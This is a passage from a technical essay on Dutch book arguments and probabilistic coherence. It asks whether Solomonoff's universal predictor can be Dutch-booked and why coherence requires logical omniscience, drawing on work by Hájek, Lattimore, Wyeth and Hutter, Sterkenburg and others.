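An agent can obey the three axioms and still be certain to lose money if the number of bets is infinite. Suppose it believes that someone will draw a whole number, with every whole number equally likely. It must give each number probability zero, because any positive probability, added up over enough numbers, would exceed 1. The agent therefore values a ticket that pays 1 if a particular number is drawn at zero, and is willing to give a bookmaker one for every number for free. Exactly one ticket wins, so the agent pays out 1.

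Countable additivity rules out such beliefs. This axiom requires that when infinitely many alternatives A₁, A₂, A₃, … exclude one another, the probability that one of them is true is the sum of their separate probabilities. In the lottery that sum is 0, but it should be 1. De Finetti and the statistician Leonard Savage both refused to make the axiom a requirement of rationality, because it forbids treating infinitely many possibilities as equally likely. Their objection does not affect a Solomonoff predictor, which does not treat its programs as equally likely.

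Even countable additivity does not protect an agent against every infinite set of bets. Suppose an agent correctly prices heads at 0.50 on each flip of a fair coin. A gambler bets 1 on heads at even odds, doubles the bet after each tail, and stops at the first head. If the first head comes on the fourth flip, for example, the gambler wins 8 after losing 1, 2 and 4. The gambler gains 1 unless the coin lands tails forever, which has probability zero, so the agent loses with probability 1 even though every bet was fair.

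The proof of the converse fails here because the expected value of an infinite sum of bets can differ from the sum of their expected values. The two are equal if the average size of the win or loss on each bet, added up over all the bets, is finite. In the doubling scheme, each bet adds 1 to that total when weighted by the chance that the gambler places it, so the total is infinite. The gambler also needs unlimited credit.

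Some philosophers deny that exposure to an infinite book is a fault. Hájek cites an example by Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne, in which Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces. Eve may eat any finite number of them without penalty, but if she eats infinitely many she must leave the Garden. She reasonably judges that eating each piece is better than refusing it, and the trouble comes only from combining infinitely many of these choices.

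### Objections to the argument

Philosophers accept both theorems for finitely many bets, but many dispute the step from prices to rational belief. A price may not reflect a belief. In a case Hájek adapts from Colin Howson, you think that if the CIA were spying on you, you would probably never find out. You might still pay a high price for a bet that you will find out, which the seller cancels if there is no spying, because you will have found out by the time anyone can settle the bet.

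People also tend to ask more for a ticket than they would pay for it. Leifer notes that this leads to a theory in which an interval replaces the single degree of belief. An agent might buy a ticket on A for at most 0.30 and sell it for at least 0.50, and buy a ticket on not-A for at most 0.50 and sell it for at least 0.70. Buying both tickets then costs at most 0.80, and selling both brings in at least 1.20. No finite set of such trades can guarantee the agent a loss, even though it has no single probability for A. The Dutch book argument assumes a single price, so it cannot show that an agent ought to have one.

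Christensen (1996) tried to weaken the link between belief and betting. He argued that an agent need not accept any bets, but its degrees of belief justify regarding certain bets as fair, and if those bets together guarantee a loss, something is wrong with the beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that whether a bet is fair depends on the agent's values as well as its beliefs, so the fault may not lie in the beliefs alone.

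Another objection is that the values of bets need not add up. Someone with 4 dollars who needs 2 for the bus might accept either of two bets that cost 2 dollars each, but not both. The proof for the third axiom assumes that an agent willing to make each trade is willing to make them all together. Skyrms answers that payoffs should be measured in utility, the value of an outcome to the agent, and not in money. He defines the combination of two bets as the bet whose utility in each case is the sum of the two bets' utilities. He compares the objection to claiming that arithmetic is wrong because a quart of water mixed with a quart of alcohol makes less than two quarts of liquid.

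This reply works, but it relies on utilities. These usually come from a theorem, which goes back to Ramsey, that anyone whose preferences obey certain rules acts as if maximizing expected utility under some set of probabilities. Hájek observes that the theorem is already an argument for the probability axioms, so the Dutch book may be redundant. Skyrms partly agrees, since he thinks a serious critic of the Dutch book argument has to challenge utility theory too. The objection has less force for artificial agents such as AIXI, whose designers can stipulate that only a sum of numerical rewards matters.

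Critics also say that exposure to a sure loss is at most a practical fault. An incoherent agent can refuse to bet, or live where there are no cunning bookmakers. It may also know in advance which decisions it will face. Leifer describes someone who must bet a dollar on one coin flip at even odds. They need to decide only whether heads or tails is likelier, so their exact probabilities make no difference, coherent or not. Hájek adds that incoherence also creates chances of a sure gain, since the agent with two prices of 0.60 could sell both tickets for 1.20 and pay out only 1. But a coherent agent would accept the same offer, because it will sell tickets for more than it thinks they are worth, so only the sure loss distinguishes the incoherent agent.

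Ramsey's own answer is that the bookmaker only exposes an inconsistency the agent already has. Holding tickets on both A and not-A is the same as holding a guaranteed payment of 1, yet the agent in the first example values the tickets at 1.20 and the guaranteed payment at 1, even if nobody ever offers it a bet. This seems to be the best reading of the argument, though it works better for some violations than for others. An agent that prices a ticket on a single certain truth at 0.90 has not obviously given one thing two different values. It may have failed to see that the claim is certain, and whether that is a fault depends on how much logic a rational agent has to know.

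### Accuracy without bets

Accuracy arguments defend the same axioms without involving money. One way to score a set of beliefs is by its squared distance from the truth, counting each true claim as 1 and each false claim as 0, so that a lower score is better. Beliefs of 0.6 in A and 0.6 in not-A score 0.4² + 0.6² = 0.52 whether A is true or false. Beliefs of 0.5 and 0.5 score 0.50 in both cases, so they are always closer to the truth.

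The same geometry shows that when beliefs break the axioms, the nearest coherent beliefs are closer to the truth in every possible case. When beliefs obey the axioms, no others can be closer in every case, because coherent beliefs have the best expected score when it is calculated with their own probabilities. The philosopher James M. Joyce developed an argument of this kind in 1998. It addresses the complaint that a sure loss is only a practical fault, but it requires a defence of the scoring rule. Squared distance is a natural choice, but some other scores, such as the sum of the absolute differences, would not support the argument.

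### Coherent but wrong

Neither argument shows that coherent beliefs are close to the truth. Leifer compares the axioms to logic, which determines what follows from a set of premises but not which premises to start from. Ramsey's essay likewise distinguishes a "lesser logic" of consistency from a larger one, and Tang (2015) finds in the essay a separate account of reasonable belief, based on reliability.

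Suppose an agent is certain that a coin has a 0.90 chance of landing heads on each independent flip, but the coin is fair. The agent's beliefs obey the probability axioms, and it updates by conditionalization. But it gives no weight to any other hypothesis, so it forecasts heads at 0.90 forever. Before each flip, someone who knows the coin is fair sells the agent a ticket that pays 1 if the coin lands heads. The agent pays 0.90 for a ticket worth 0.50 and loses about 400 over a thousand flips. This is not a Dutch book, because the agent would have gained 100 if every flip had landed heads. Hájek notes that even a bookmaker who knows exactly what will happen can take a coherent agent's money only in the circumstances that actually occur.

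Suppose a second agent starts with half its belief on the fair coin and half on the coin that lands heads nine times in ten. It pays 0.70 for the first ticket, but the price it will pay soon falls towards 0.50. After n flips, its weight on the wrong hypothesis is on average at most ½ · 0.895ⁿ, and its expected loss on each ticket is 0.4 times its current weight on that hypothesis. If it buys one ticket before every flip forever, its expected total loss is less than 2. The agents are equally coherent, and the second does better only because its prior gave the true hypothesis some weight.

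## Whether Solomonoff's predictor can be Dutch-booked

Solomonoff's predictor, M, is Bayesian in that it updates by conditionalization, so Lewis's strategy for exploiting agents that plan to update in some other way doesn't work against it. But the theorem that protects agents that conditionalize from Dutch books also requires their prices to obey the probability axioms at every moment. M's prices don't, so the theorem doesn't apply to M.

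### A sure loss after two zeros

Suppose an agent uses the toy prior's forecasts as its prices and has seen 00. It prices a ticket on 0 at 17/26 and a ticket on 1 at 1/26. A bookmaker buys both for 18/26, or about 0.69. Whichever symbol comes next, one of the tickets pays 1, so the agent loses 8/26, or about 0.31.

On a universal machine, such a gap follows every string, so a bookmaker could buy both tickets every time without knowing either price.

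The gap can come as close as one likes to a full unit. Lattimore and colleagues show this with a procedure that starts from a number n and an empty string:

1. Approximate M from below. Whenever the estimate for one of the string's two extensions exceeds 2⁻ⁿ, add the other symbol to the string.
2. Each addition leaves behind more than 2⁻ⁿ of M's probability, so the string stops growing after fewer than 2ⁿ additions.
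3. Once it stops, M gives each of the two extensions at most 2⁻ⁿ.
4. M gives the string itself at least a constant times 2^(−K(n)), because a program needs only n to carry out the procedure.

The two tickets together therefore cost at most a constant times 2^(1 − n + K(n)). This bound approaches zero as n grows, because K(n) is only about as large as the logarithm of n. Lattimore and colleagues join such strings end to end to obtain one infinite sequence on which the combined price repeatedly falls towards zero.

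There are three ways to repair the prices. After 00 they give the following.

| | Ticket on 0 | Ticket on 1 | Ticket on "nothing follows" |
|---|---|---|---|
| M's own prices | 17/26 | 1/26 | – |
| Normalized | 17/18 | 1/18 | – |
| Stopping counts as an outcome | 17/26 | 1/26 | 8/26 |
| Separate prices | buy at 17/26, sell at 25/26 | buy at 1/26, sell at 9/26 | – |

### Normalizing the prices

M_norm is an ordinary probability measure, so the converse theorem applies to it, and no finite set of bets can guarantee a loss. But normalizing makes the predictor less computable, since M_norm, unlike M, is not lower semicomputable. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* gives the reason. The probabilities that M_norm gives to all strings of one length add up to 1. If an algorithm could approximate each of them from below, it could also approximate any one of them from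 above by subtracting its approximations of the others from 1. M_norm would then be computable, but it dominates every computable measure, and Putnam's argument shows that no computable measure can do that.

This matters little to a forecaster, because predicting with M_norm is no harder than predicting with M. Lattimore and colleagues point out that the forecasts of both are limit computable but not computable in any stronger sense.

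The measure mixture, which deletes the programs that fall silent, is even harder to compute. The same paper on computability proves that it is not limit computable for at least one universal machine. Deleting the right programs requires knowing which ones print forever, and watching them run can't settle that, because a silent program may start printing again and one that is printing may stop. The paper requires any ideal method to be at least limit computable, because otherwise no ordinary computer can approach it.

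Sterkenburg asks why someone who accepts a limit-computable measure such as M_norm would not prefer a plain mixture of all limit-computable measures. One answer is that the mixture would not itself be limit computable, because Putnam's argument applies again at that level. Wyeth and Hutter doubt that there is any canonical way to redistribute the missing probability.

Normalization also improves some predictions. M_norm learns to predict bits that copy the bit before them. More generally, Lattimore and colleagues prove that if a computable rule predicts only some of the bits in a sequence and is always right when it does, M_norm learns to predict those bits too. For example, in a list of scanned characters and their labels, such a rule might predict every label even though the images follow no pattern.

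Writing each bit twice in the sequence on which the two tickets become almost worthless produces a sequence of copied bits on which M fails. On that sequence, M's price for the correct copy is infinitely often below 1 by at least some fixed amount. An opponent who has noticed the copying can buy that ticket every time, never lose, and win without limit. Against M_norm, the gain on each ticket shrinks to zero. Lattimore and colleagues left open in 2011 whether those shrinking gains have a finite total.

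### Betting on the end of the sequence

One can instead keep M's prices and add a third ticket, which pays 1 if no further symbol comes. After 00 it costs 8/26, and the three prices add up to 1. An agent that sells only the tickets on 0 and 1 now makes money if no further symbol comes.

| | A 0 follows | A 1 follows | Nothing follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent receives for both tickets | +18/26 | +18/26 | +18/26 |
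| Agent pays out | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Agent's net result | −8/26 | −8/26 | +18/26 |

This works for every string at once, because of the single probability measure P over finite and infinite sequences that Wyeth and Hutter's extension theorem matches with M. For every x,

M(x) = P(the sequence is a finite string beginning with x) + P(the sequence is infinite and begins with x)

For the toy prior, P is as follows.

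| Complete sequence | Probability |
|---|---|
| Nothing at all | 3/8 |
| Exactly 00 | 1/8 |
| Zeros forever | 1/4 |
| 0101... forever | 1/8 |
| A run of fair coin flips | 1/8 |

P is unique because the probability it assigns to the sequence being exactly x must equal the semimeasure loss at x, and M then determines the rest. Since P obeys the probability axioms, the converse Dutch book theorem implies that an agent that bets according to P cannot be Dutch-booked.

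M keeps its computability under this reading, but the new ticket is hard to settle. If the program prints another symbol, the ticket has lost, but however long the program stays silent, the holder can never prove that the ticket has won. If the symbols arrive on a schedule, a missing symbol settles the bet, but the gap is then another observation, and Sterkenburg's objection that it belongs in the sequence as a symbol applies again.

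The agent still loses 8/26 to a bookmaker who knows that the data will continue. This is now an ordinary loss from the mistaken belief that the data might end, rather than a Dutch book. On a universal machine the agent never completely gives up that belief, but its total expected loss is limited. If the forecasts for 0 and 1 add up to 1 − ℓ, their relative entropy from the true probabilities is at least ℓ. The expected relative entropies add up to at most K(μ) ln 2, so if K(μ) = 100, a bookmaker who buys one pair of tickets before every symbol gains at most 69.3 in expectation over the whole infinite sequence. For AIXI, researchers usually interpret the end of the sequence as the agent's death.

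### Separate prices for buying and selling

The other reading that Wyeth and Hutter consider is that the missing probability represents ignorance. On that reading, M stands for the set of all probability measures that give every event at least as much probability as M does.

An agent with such a set can refuse every trade that has a negative expected value under any member. After 00 it will pay up to 17/26 for a ticket on 0 and sell one for 25/26 or more. Buying tickets on both 0 and 1 costs it at most 18/26, and selling both brings in at least 34/26, so neither deal is a sure loss. M_norm's prices always lie between the agent's buying and selling prices. Every trade the agent accepts, now or later, therefore has an expected value of at least zero under M_norm, so no finite series of trades can lose in every case.

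The agent values a bundle of tickets at its lowest expected value under any member, called the Choquet integral. Suppose a bundle pays 2 if a 0 follows and 1 if a 1 follows. The member with the lowest expected value assigns all of the missing 8/26 to the 1, so the bundle is worth 2 · 17/26 + 9/26 = 43/26. Valued separately, the tickets would be worth only 35/26 in total. A bundle that pays 1 either way is worth exactly 1, whereas at M's own prices it was worth 18/26.

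The agent avoids being Dutch-booked by refusing trades. It will neither buy nor sell a ticket on 0 at a price of 0.8, even if it has to choose something. Wyeth and Hutter concede that ignorance alone does not justify valuing everything by the worst case.

Before any data arrive, separate buying and selling prices protect an agent that must stop calculating early. Its buying price for a ticket on an opening string x is M(x), and its estimates of M(x) only rise, so an early estimate gives a bid that is too low. By the same reasoning, an early selling price is too high. The agent may miss a good trade but cannot overpay. If it both bought and sold at the rising estimate, a bookmaker could buy a ticket early and sell it back later for more. Wyeth and Hutter prove more generally that if a payoff is continuous, never negative and lower semicomputable, its worst-case value is also lower semicomputable.

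Observations complicate this, because there are two ways to update the set. One is to condition M on 00 first and then form the set, which gives the range from 17/26 to 25/26. Its lower end is M's forecast, which no algorithm can approximate from below. The other is to condition every member of the original set on 00. Some members had given the 3/8 that the toy prior loses before the first symbol to sequences beginning 00, so the range widens to between 17/50 and 49/50. The lower end is now

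M(000) / (1 − M(1) − M(01)) = (17/64) / (50/64)

An algorithm can approximate the numerator from below and the denominator from above, so the agent's bids are safe again. But the agent hardly learns. As it sees more zeros, its buying price for the next zero approaches only 1/3, because half of the original probability remains unassigned and no observation can rule out any way of assigning it.

No agent can both learn every computable pattern and have bids that are safe whenever the calculation stops. This follows from an argument that Sterkenburg gives for M's forecasts, which applies to any predictor that learns every computable sequence. If an algorithm could approximate such a predictor's forecasts from below, we could build a sequence by writing 1s until the estimate for another 1 passes one half, then writing a 0, and repeating. Each run of 1s must end, because any finite string followed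 by 1s forever is computable, so the predictor would learn it. The resulting sequence is computable too, yet the predictor gives a 1 a probability above one half just before each of infinitely many 0s, so it has not learned the sequence.

### A ceiling on a bettor's winnings

Dominance limits what many bettors can win from M, even if the prices are left unrepaired. Suppose a bettor starts with 1 and, before every symbol, spends all its capital on tickets at M's prices, dividing the money between 0 and 1 by some rule. Let ν(x) be the product of the fractions it placed on the symbols of x. A unit of money placed on the symbol a buys 1/M(a | x) tickets, so after the string x

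capital = ν(x) / M(x)

If ν is a lower semicomputable semimeasure, it is one of M's hypotheses and has some weight w. Dominance gives M(x) ≥ wν(x), so the capital never exceeds 1/w on any sequence. Taking logarithms of this bound gives the log-loss guarantee again, which Sterkenburg proves for mixtures in general.

In the toy prior, "all zeros" has weight 1/4, so a bettor who puts everything on zeros can never have more than 4. The table shows what happens to that bettor, and to one who always buys equal numbers of both tickets, while zeros keep coming.

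| Capital | After 0 | After 00 | After 000 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All on zeros, at M's prices | 16/9 = 1.78 | 32/13 = 2.46 | 64/17 = 3.76 | 4 |
| All on zeros, at M_norm's prices | 1.11 | 1.54 | 1.63 | 1.73 |
| Equal numbers of both, at M's prices | 1.60 | 1.60 | 2.31 | 2.31 |

The ceiling can be very high. A bettor whose strategy has a weight of 2⁻¹⁰⁰ could in principle turn 1 into 2¹⁰⁰, which is about 10³⁰. But its wealth can never exceed that amount, so it can double its money at most 100 more times than it halves it.

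The second bettor in the table shows why the condition on ν is needed. This bettor repeats the original Dutch book, buying both tickets each round and reinvesting all the winnings. It divides its capital between the tickets in proportion to M_norm's forecasts. Because M_norm is not lower semicomputable, dominance sets no limit on this capital, which grows without bound on the sequence that Lattimore and colleagues constructed. If M_norm sets the prices, this bettor only breaks even, and the ceiling for the other strategies still holds because M_norm is never smaller than M.

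### Losing to someone who knows more

An agent with repaired prices can still lose steadily to an opponent who knows the true probabilities μ. Suppose that before each symbol, the opponent trades one ticket on that symbol being 1, buying when the agent's price is too low and selling when it is too high. The agent's expected loss on each ticket is the absolute difference between its price and the true probability.

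Solomonoff's theorem limits the expected sum of the squares of these distances to ½K(μ) ln 2, but it doesn't limit the sum of the distances themselves. For a fixed number of bets n, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

expected total loss ≤ √(n · ½K(μ) ln 2)

For a source with K(μ) = 100, the limits are as follows.

| Number of bets | Greatest expected loss | Per bet |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 59 | 0.59 |
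| 10,000 | 589 | 0.059 |
| 1,000,000 | 5,887 | 0.0059 |

The loss per bet approaches zero, but the theorem allows the total to grow forever. This isn't a Dutch book, because the opponent profits from knowing μ and can still lose any single bet. A better predictor might not avoid the loss either. Hutter's *Optimality of Universal Bayesian Sequence Prediction for General Loss and Alphabet* shows this for prediction errors, where the bound on the excess also grows with a square root. For some classes of sources, every predictor's excess essentially reaches that bound.

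The same mathematics also gives a guarantee when the agent chooses the bets. *General Loss Bounds for Universal Sequence Prediction* describes a game in which a player stakes money, takes an action, sees an outcome and receives a payout. The player's actions do not influence the outcomes. If a player who knew μ could make a steady average profit, one who relies on the universal mixture will eventually make the same average profit. Hutter shows that the gap between the two averages shrinks at least as fast as a constant divided by √n.

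His loss bound also limits how many rounds the uninformed player can take to reach an expected profit. Suppose the profit on each round lies between −1 and 1, the informed player averages 0.1 a round, and K(μ) is 100. The uninformed player may be behind at first, but its expected total profit is positive after about 53,000 rounds.

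## Why such a reasoner must be logically omniscient

Normalizing M's prices, or adding a ticket that pays if the sequence ends, prevents a sure loss on bets about the next symbol. Avoiding a sure loss on bets about mathematics is harder, because the probability axioms require a coherent agent to assign probability 1 to every statement that logic can prove and 0 to every statement it can disprove. An agent that is unsure about such a statement can be made to lose for certain by anyone who has worked out the answer.

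### From the axioms to omniscience

One axiom of probability gives probability 1 to every statement that is certain to be true. On the usual reading, this includes all logical truths, however long or hard to check. A coherent agent must therefore be as sure of a ten-page tautology as it is of "it will rain or it won't".

The axioms also govern what follows from a belief. Suppose A entails B, so that A cannot be true while B is false. Then A and not-B exclude each other, and their probabilities add:

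P(A or not-B) = P(A) + P(not-B) = P(A) + 1 − P(B)

No probability is greater than 1, so P(A) ≤ P(B). The agent must therefore be at least as confident in every consequence of a belief as in the belief itself. If it is certain of the axioms of arithmetic, it must be certain of every theorem.

*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If the claim is true, then 1 + 1 = 2 entails it, because a mathematical truth follows from any statement. A perfect Bayesian must be at least as sure of a statement as of anything that entails it, so it must then be at least as sure of the claim about the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2.

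People don't reason like this, and it isn't obvious that they should. A student who has checked three of the four rows of a truth table is reasonably more confident than at the start, but still not certain. MacFie (2017), in *Plausibility and probability in deductive reasoning*, recalls a similar example from Kurt Gödel, about the claim that for every n, at least one digit of π between the nth and the n²th is not zero. Gödel held that this claim becomes more probable as one verifies it for larger and larger n. But if the claim is provable, the axioms require its probability to be 1 before anyone checks a digit, so checking can't raise it.

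### The multiplication bet

Suppose an agent prices a ticket on "97 times 103 is 9,991" at 0.70 and a ticket on the opposite at 0.30. The prices add up to 1, so a bookmaker who can't multiply can't exploit them. A bookmaker who has done the multiplication can buy the first ticket and is certain to profit.

| | The product is 9,991 | The product is something else |
|---|---|---|
| Agent receives | +0.70 | +0.70 |
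| Agent pays out | −1.00 | 0 |
| Agent's net result | −0.30 | +0.70 |

The agent considers the bet fair because it calculates an expected value of 0.7 × (−0.30) + 0.3 × 0.70 = 0. But the product is 9,991, so the case in the right-hand column cannot happen. The agent loses 0.30 in every possible case, so this sale alone is a Dutch book.

A bookmaker can make a Dutch book against an agent by using any one logical fact that the agent doesn't know, a general point that Garrabrant and colleagues credit to the philosopher Ellery Eells. Immunity to every Dutch book therefore requires knowing every logical fact on which somebody might offer a bet. Leonard Savage, in a remark quoted at the start of a paper by Hacking, observed that a person who has to bet on a remote digit of π can obey the theory only by calculating the digit, even if the calculation costs more than the prize.

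The agent's mistake here looks more like ignorance than the inconsistency Ramsey took a Dutch book to reveal, because the agent would have to multiply to find out that the ticket is worth as much as a guaranteed payment of 1. Some proposals for limited reasoners instead count as possible every case that the agent has not yet ruled out. The sale is then no longer a Dutch book, but the agent is protected only against bookmakers who have calculated no more than it has.

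### What the exact value of M contains

M assigns probabilities to strings, not sentences, so it gives no price for the multiplication ticket. But M(x) sums the weights of the programs that eventually print x, so calculating it requires logical knowledge of which programs do.

In the toy machine from earlier, flips beginning 101 printed nothing. Suppose they instead run a program that searches the even numbers above 2 for one that is not the sum of two primes, prints a 1 if it finds one, and otherwise prints nothing. Goldbach's conjecture is that no such number exists. The new program has weight 1/8, and the fair coin already contributed 1/16 to M(1), so M(1) is 1/16 if the conjecture is true and 3/16 if it is false. An algorithm that approximates M from below can raise its estimate if the search succeeds, but while the search is still running, both values remain possible.

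On a universal machine, the single number M(1) contains the answer to every question of this kind. Anyone who had its exact value could find out whether a given program q ever stops:

1. Write a program that runs q silently and prints a 1 if q stops. Let n be its length in bits.
2. Run all programs in parallel, adding up the weights of those whose first symbol is a 1, until the total is less than 2⁻ⁿ below M(1).
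3. If the program from step 1 has not printed by then, it never will, because its weight of 2⁻ⁿ would push the total above M(1).

No algorithm can tell for every program whether it stops, so no algorithm can calculate M(1) to any desired accuracy.

### Certainty, prediction and computing power

People who call Solomonoff's reasoner logically omniscient may mean that it is certain of every logical truth, that it knows what every hypothesis predicts, or that it has unlimited computing power. Only some of these claims are true of M.

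M is defined to include everything that every hypothesis predicts. A program that calculates for a billion years before printing its next symbol affects the forecast exactly as if the symbol had been printed immediately.

M is not certain of every logical truth. For example, writing 1 for each prime and 0 for every other whole number, starting from 2, gives the sequence 1101010001 and so on. Each symbol represents a fact of arithmetic, yet M begins with no special confidence in any of them. If the shortest program for the sequence has 100 bits, M may give the true symbol a probability of one half or less up to 100 times. A buyer who knows the primes could make a sure profit at those prices, as in the multiplication bet. M's normalized prices are still coherent as prices on symbols, because the definition of a sequence doesn't require the next symbol to be a 1, and only someone who knows what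 the symbols stand for can be certain of the loss.

M can learn a good deal about questions that no algorithm can answer. Suppose the data record whether each of a million programs ever stops. A short program can print the whole record if it contains the number of programs and the number that stop, since it can run them all until that many have stopped and conclude that the rest never will. If this program takes 300 bits, M's total log loss on the million answers is at most 208 nats, compared with 693,147 for a forecaster that gives each answer a probability of one half. However, the endless record covering all programs is not computable, so Solomonoff's theorem doesn't guarantee that M's forecasts on it approach certainty.

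"Unlimited computing power" may mean only the ability to finish any calculation that ends, however long it takes. A reasoner with that ability would never lose the multiplication bet, and MacFie remarks that the problem of deductive uncertainty disappears if one allows arbitrary computations. He considers only questions that an algorithm can decide, partly because bets on undecidable ones might never pay out. But a reasoner that must finish calculating before it answers is still computable, and it cannot produce M's forecasts because M's definition also uses the outcomes of searches that go on forever.

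### A sequence that defeats any computable predictor

Every predictor with M's learning ability is incomputable, so a cleverer design than Solomonoff's formula could not avoid the problem. This follows from Putnam's 1963 argument, which also ruled out a list of all computable measures. Putnam thought that an inductive method like Carnap's should be computable and should eventually detect any computable pattern, and he proved that no method can meet both requirements. Sterkenburg notes that Putnam modelled his original proof on Gödel's. The simpler version given earlier always picks a next symbol to which the predictor gives a probability of at most one half.

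For example, Laplace's rule gives each symbol a probability of one half before any data, so we write 0, as we do for every tie. It then gives another 0 a probability of 2/3, so we write the less likely symbol, 1. That restores the tie, so we write 0, and so on. The result, 0101..., is easy to continue, but Laplace's rule never gives the correct symbol a probability above one half.

Adding "alternate" to the predictor's hypotheses doesn't help for long. Suppose a new predictor gives half its weight to that hypothesis and half to Laplace's rule. It first gives 0 a probability of 3/4, so we write 1, which refutes "alternate". After that only Laplace's rule is left, and continuing as before gives the sequence 10 followed by 0101... We can build a new sequence of this kind for every improved predictor.

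A program containing the predictor generates the sequence, so the sequence is computable. (The program may be unable to tell a forecast of exactly one half from one slightly above it, but it can calculate forecasts to within 0.1. The symbol it writes then has a probability of at most 0.6, which is still low enough to stop the predictor from learning.) If the program is 110 bits long, M gives the true symbol a probability of one half or less at most 110 times, while the computable predictor does so at every step.

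The argument also applies to limit-computable predictors, and Sterkenburg concludes that no higher level of computability contains a predictor universal for its own level.

### Degrees of incomputability

Some incomputable quantities are much further from being computable than others. Logicians sort them into the arithmetical hierarchy by how often a definition has to switch between "there is" and "for every". The statement M(x) > q is near the bottom, because it means only that there is a stage at which the rising estimate of M(x) passes q. A forecast needs a switch, because M(a | x) exceeds q only if there is an estimate of M(xa) that is greater than q times every estimate of M(x).

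Leike and Hutter's *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* classifies M, M_norm and the measure mixture (which leaves out programs with finite output).

| | Probability of a string | Forecast of what follows |
|---|---|---|
| M | Computable from below | Limit computable |
| M_norm | Limit computable | Limit computable |
| Measure mixture | Computable from above, given a list of which programs stop | Limit computable, given that list |
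| Normalized measure mixture | Limit computable, given that list | Limit computable, given that list |

M's probabilities are not computable, and no algorithm can approximate the limit-computable entries in the first two rows with estimates that only rise or only fall. For the measure mixture, Leike and Hutter prove this only for some universal machines.

Leike and Hutter's proof uses programs that print forever only if a hard-to-check condition holds. For example, let the nth program print a short label and then another 0 each time some program Tₙ finishes on the next possible input. It prints forever exactly when Tₙ stops on every input, so only then does its weight belong in the measure mixture. Leike and Hutter design a universal machine on which the probabilities of two particular strings are equal if the weight does not belong and differ by 2^(−n−2) if it does. An algorithm whose guesses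 converged to those two probabilities could therefore determine in the limit whether Tₙ stops on every input, which no algorithm can do for all programs.

AIXI uses an analogue of M for environments, so *On the Computability of AIXI* takes these levels as its starting point.

### No computable prices for arithmetic

A Bayesian could try to avoid strings and give probabilities directly to mathematical sentences. In *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*, Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026) prove that such an assignment is not computable if it gives probability 1 to every theorem of Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers, and adds the probabilities of sentences that those axioms show to be incompatible.

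The result rests on Gödel's first incompleteness theorem of 1931. If a consistent theory includes basic arithmetic and an algorithm can list its axioms, there is a sentence that the theory neither proves nor refutes. So no algorithm can decide membership of a consistent theory that includes Peano arithmetic and settles every sentence, because the algorithm could then list the entire theory as its own axioms. A computable coherent assignment P would make such an algorithm possible:

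1. Go through all sentences of arithmetic in order, building a collection whose members have a positive probability of all being true together.
2. For the next sentence S, the probability of "the collection and S" plus that of "the collection and not-S" equals the probability of the collection, so at least one of the two is positive. Calculate both with increasing accuracy until one is clearly above zero, and add S or not-S accordingly.
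3. The collection stays consistent with Peano arithmetic, because P gives probability zero to anything that the axioms refute. It includes every theorem, because the denial of a theorem has probability zero.
4. The collection eventually includes each sentence or its negation, and an algorithm decides which. Gödel's theorem rules this out.

The clash also has a betting version. Suppose an algorithm sets an agent's prices for all sentences of arithmetic, where the price of a sentence is what the agent will pay or accept for a ticket that pays 1 if the sentence is true and 0 otherwise. A standard technique lets us write a program q that refers to its own code. It calculates the agent's price for "q prints 1" to within 0.1, then prints 0 if the estimate is above 0.5 and prints 1 otherwise. If q prints 0, the agent will pay at least 0.40 for a worthless ticket. If q prints 1, the agent will sell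 a ticket worth 1 for at most 0.60. Anyone who runs q before betting is therefore certain to gain at least 0.40 from the agent. Every computable agent that prices all such sentences is open to some version of the multiplication bet, however good it is at arithmetic.

Limit-computable agents can be coherent in this sense. Mercier and colleagues construct one by starting with the theorems and going through the other sentences in turn. If the sentences already accepted refute a sentence, they add its negation; if not, they add the sentence. An algorithm can search for a refutation and guess that there is none until it finds one, so its guesses eventually settle. The accepted sentences get probability 1 and the rest get 0. An agent with these probabilities could never learn by conditionalization, but an agent that averages several such assignments, built from different empirical assumptions,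 can.

A stronger form of omniscience makes the probabilities impossible to compute, even as the limit of successive approximations. Haim Gaifman and Marc Snir proposed in 1982 that an agent should be certain of every truth of arithmetic, provable or not. Their framework includes this condition: the probability that some number has a property is the limit, as n grows, of the probability that some number up to n has it. Goldbach's conjecture, for example, is that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. Calculation settles each case, so a coherent agent is already certain about each one, and the condition then forces it to be certain whether the conjecture is true. Repeating the argument for more complicated sentences gives every sentence of arithmetic a probability of 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false. Alfred Tarski proved that no formula of arithmetic can define the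 set of true arithmetic sentences, so no formula can define these probabilities either.

Gaifman and Snir responded by requiring only that the probabilities of simple empirical statements be definable. Mercier and colleagues object that this gives up the mathematical hypotheses that were the reason for wanting a rich language.

### Ideals and guidance

Rathmanner and Hutter, who defend Solomonoff induction, call its incomputability the approach's most significant drawback. Defenders usually reply that an unattainable ideal can still be useful. In 1997 Solomonoff called algorithmic probability a "gold standard" for induction, and Sterkenburg compares this view to ideal epistemology, in which philosophers study standards that people cannot meet but might approach. Some philosophers, such as Declan Smithies, accept logical omniscience as a requirement of ideal rationality.

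This defence has some force. The bound on M's log loss holds whether or not anyone can run M, and it shows that one predictor can do as well as any computable predictor, up to a fixed amount of extra loss for each. Putnam's argument shows that no computable predictor can have this guarantee, which is useful to know before trying to build one. The standard also correctly identifies the error in the multiplication bet, since 0.70 is a worse price for that ticket than 1.

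The omniscient standard is much less helpful for deciding what to do next. Suppose a ticket on a remote digit of π pays 1 and calculating the digit costs 5. An agent that prices each of the ten possible digits at 0.10 can lose at most 0.90 on one ticket, so it is better off not calculating. By the omniscient standard, 0.10 is the wrong price, but the standard leaves out the cost of correcting it. MacFie argues on these grounds that an incomputable prior cannot be the right compromise between the quality of beliefs and the computation they require.

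Moving part of the way towards the ideal can also make an agent easier to exploit. Suppose the agent in the multiplication bet works out the product and raises its price for 9,991 from 0.70 to 1, but leaves its price for the opposite at 0.30. Its prices are now closer to the correct ones, but they add up to 1.30, so a bookmaker who doesn't know the product can sell it both tickets for a sure profit of 0.30. Before the correction, only someone who knew the product could have been sure of winning.

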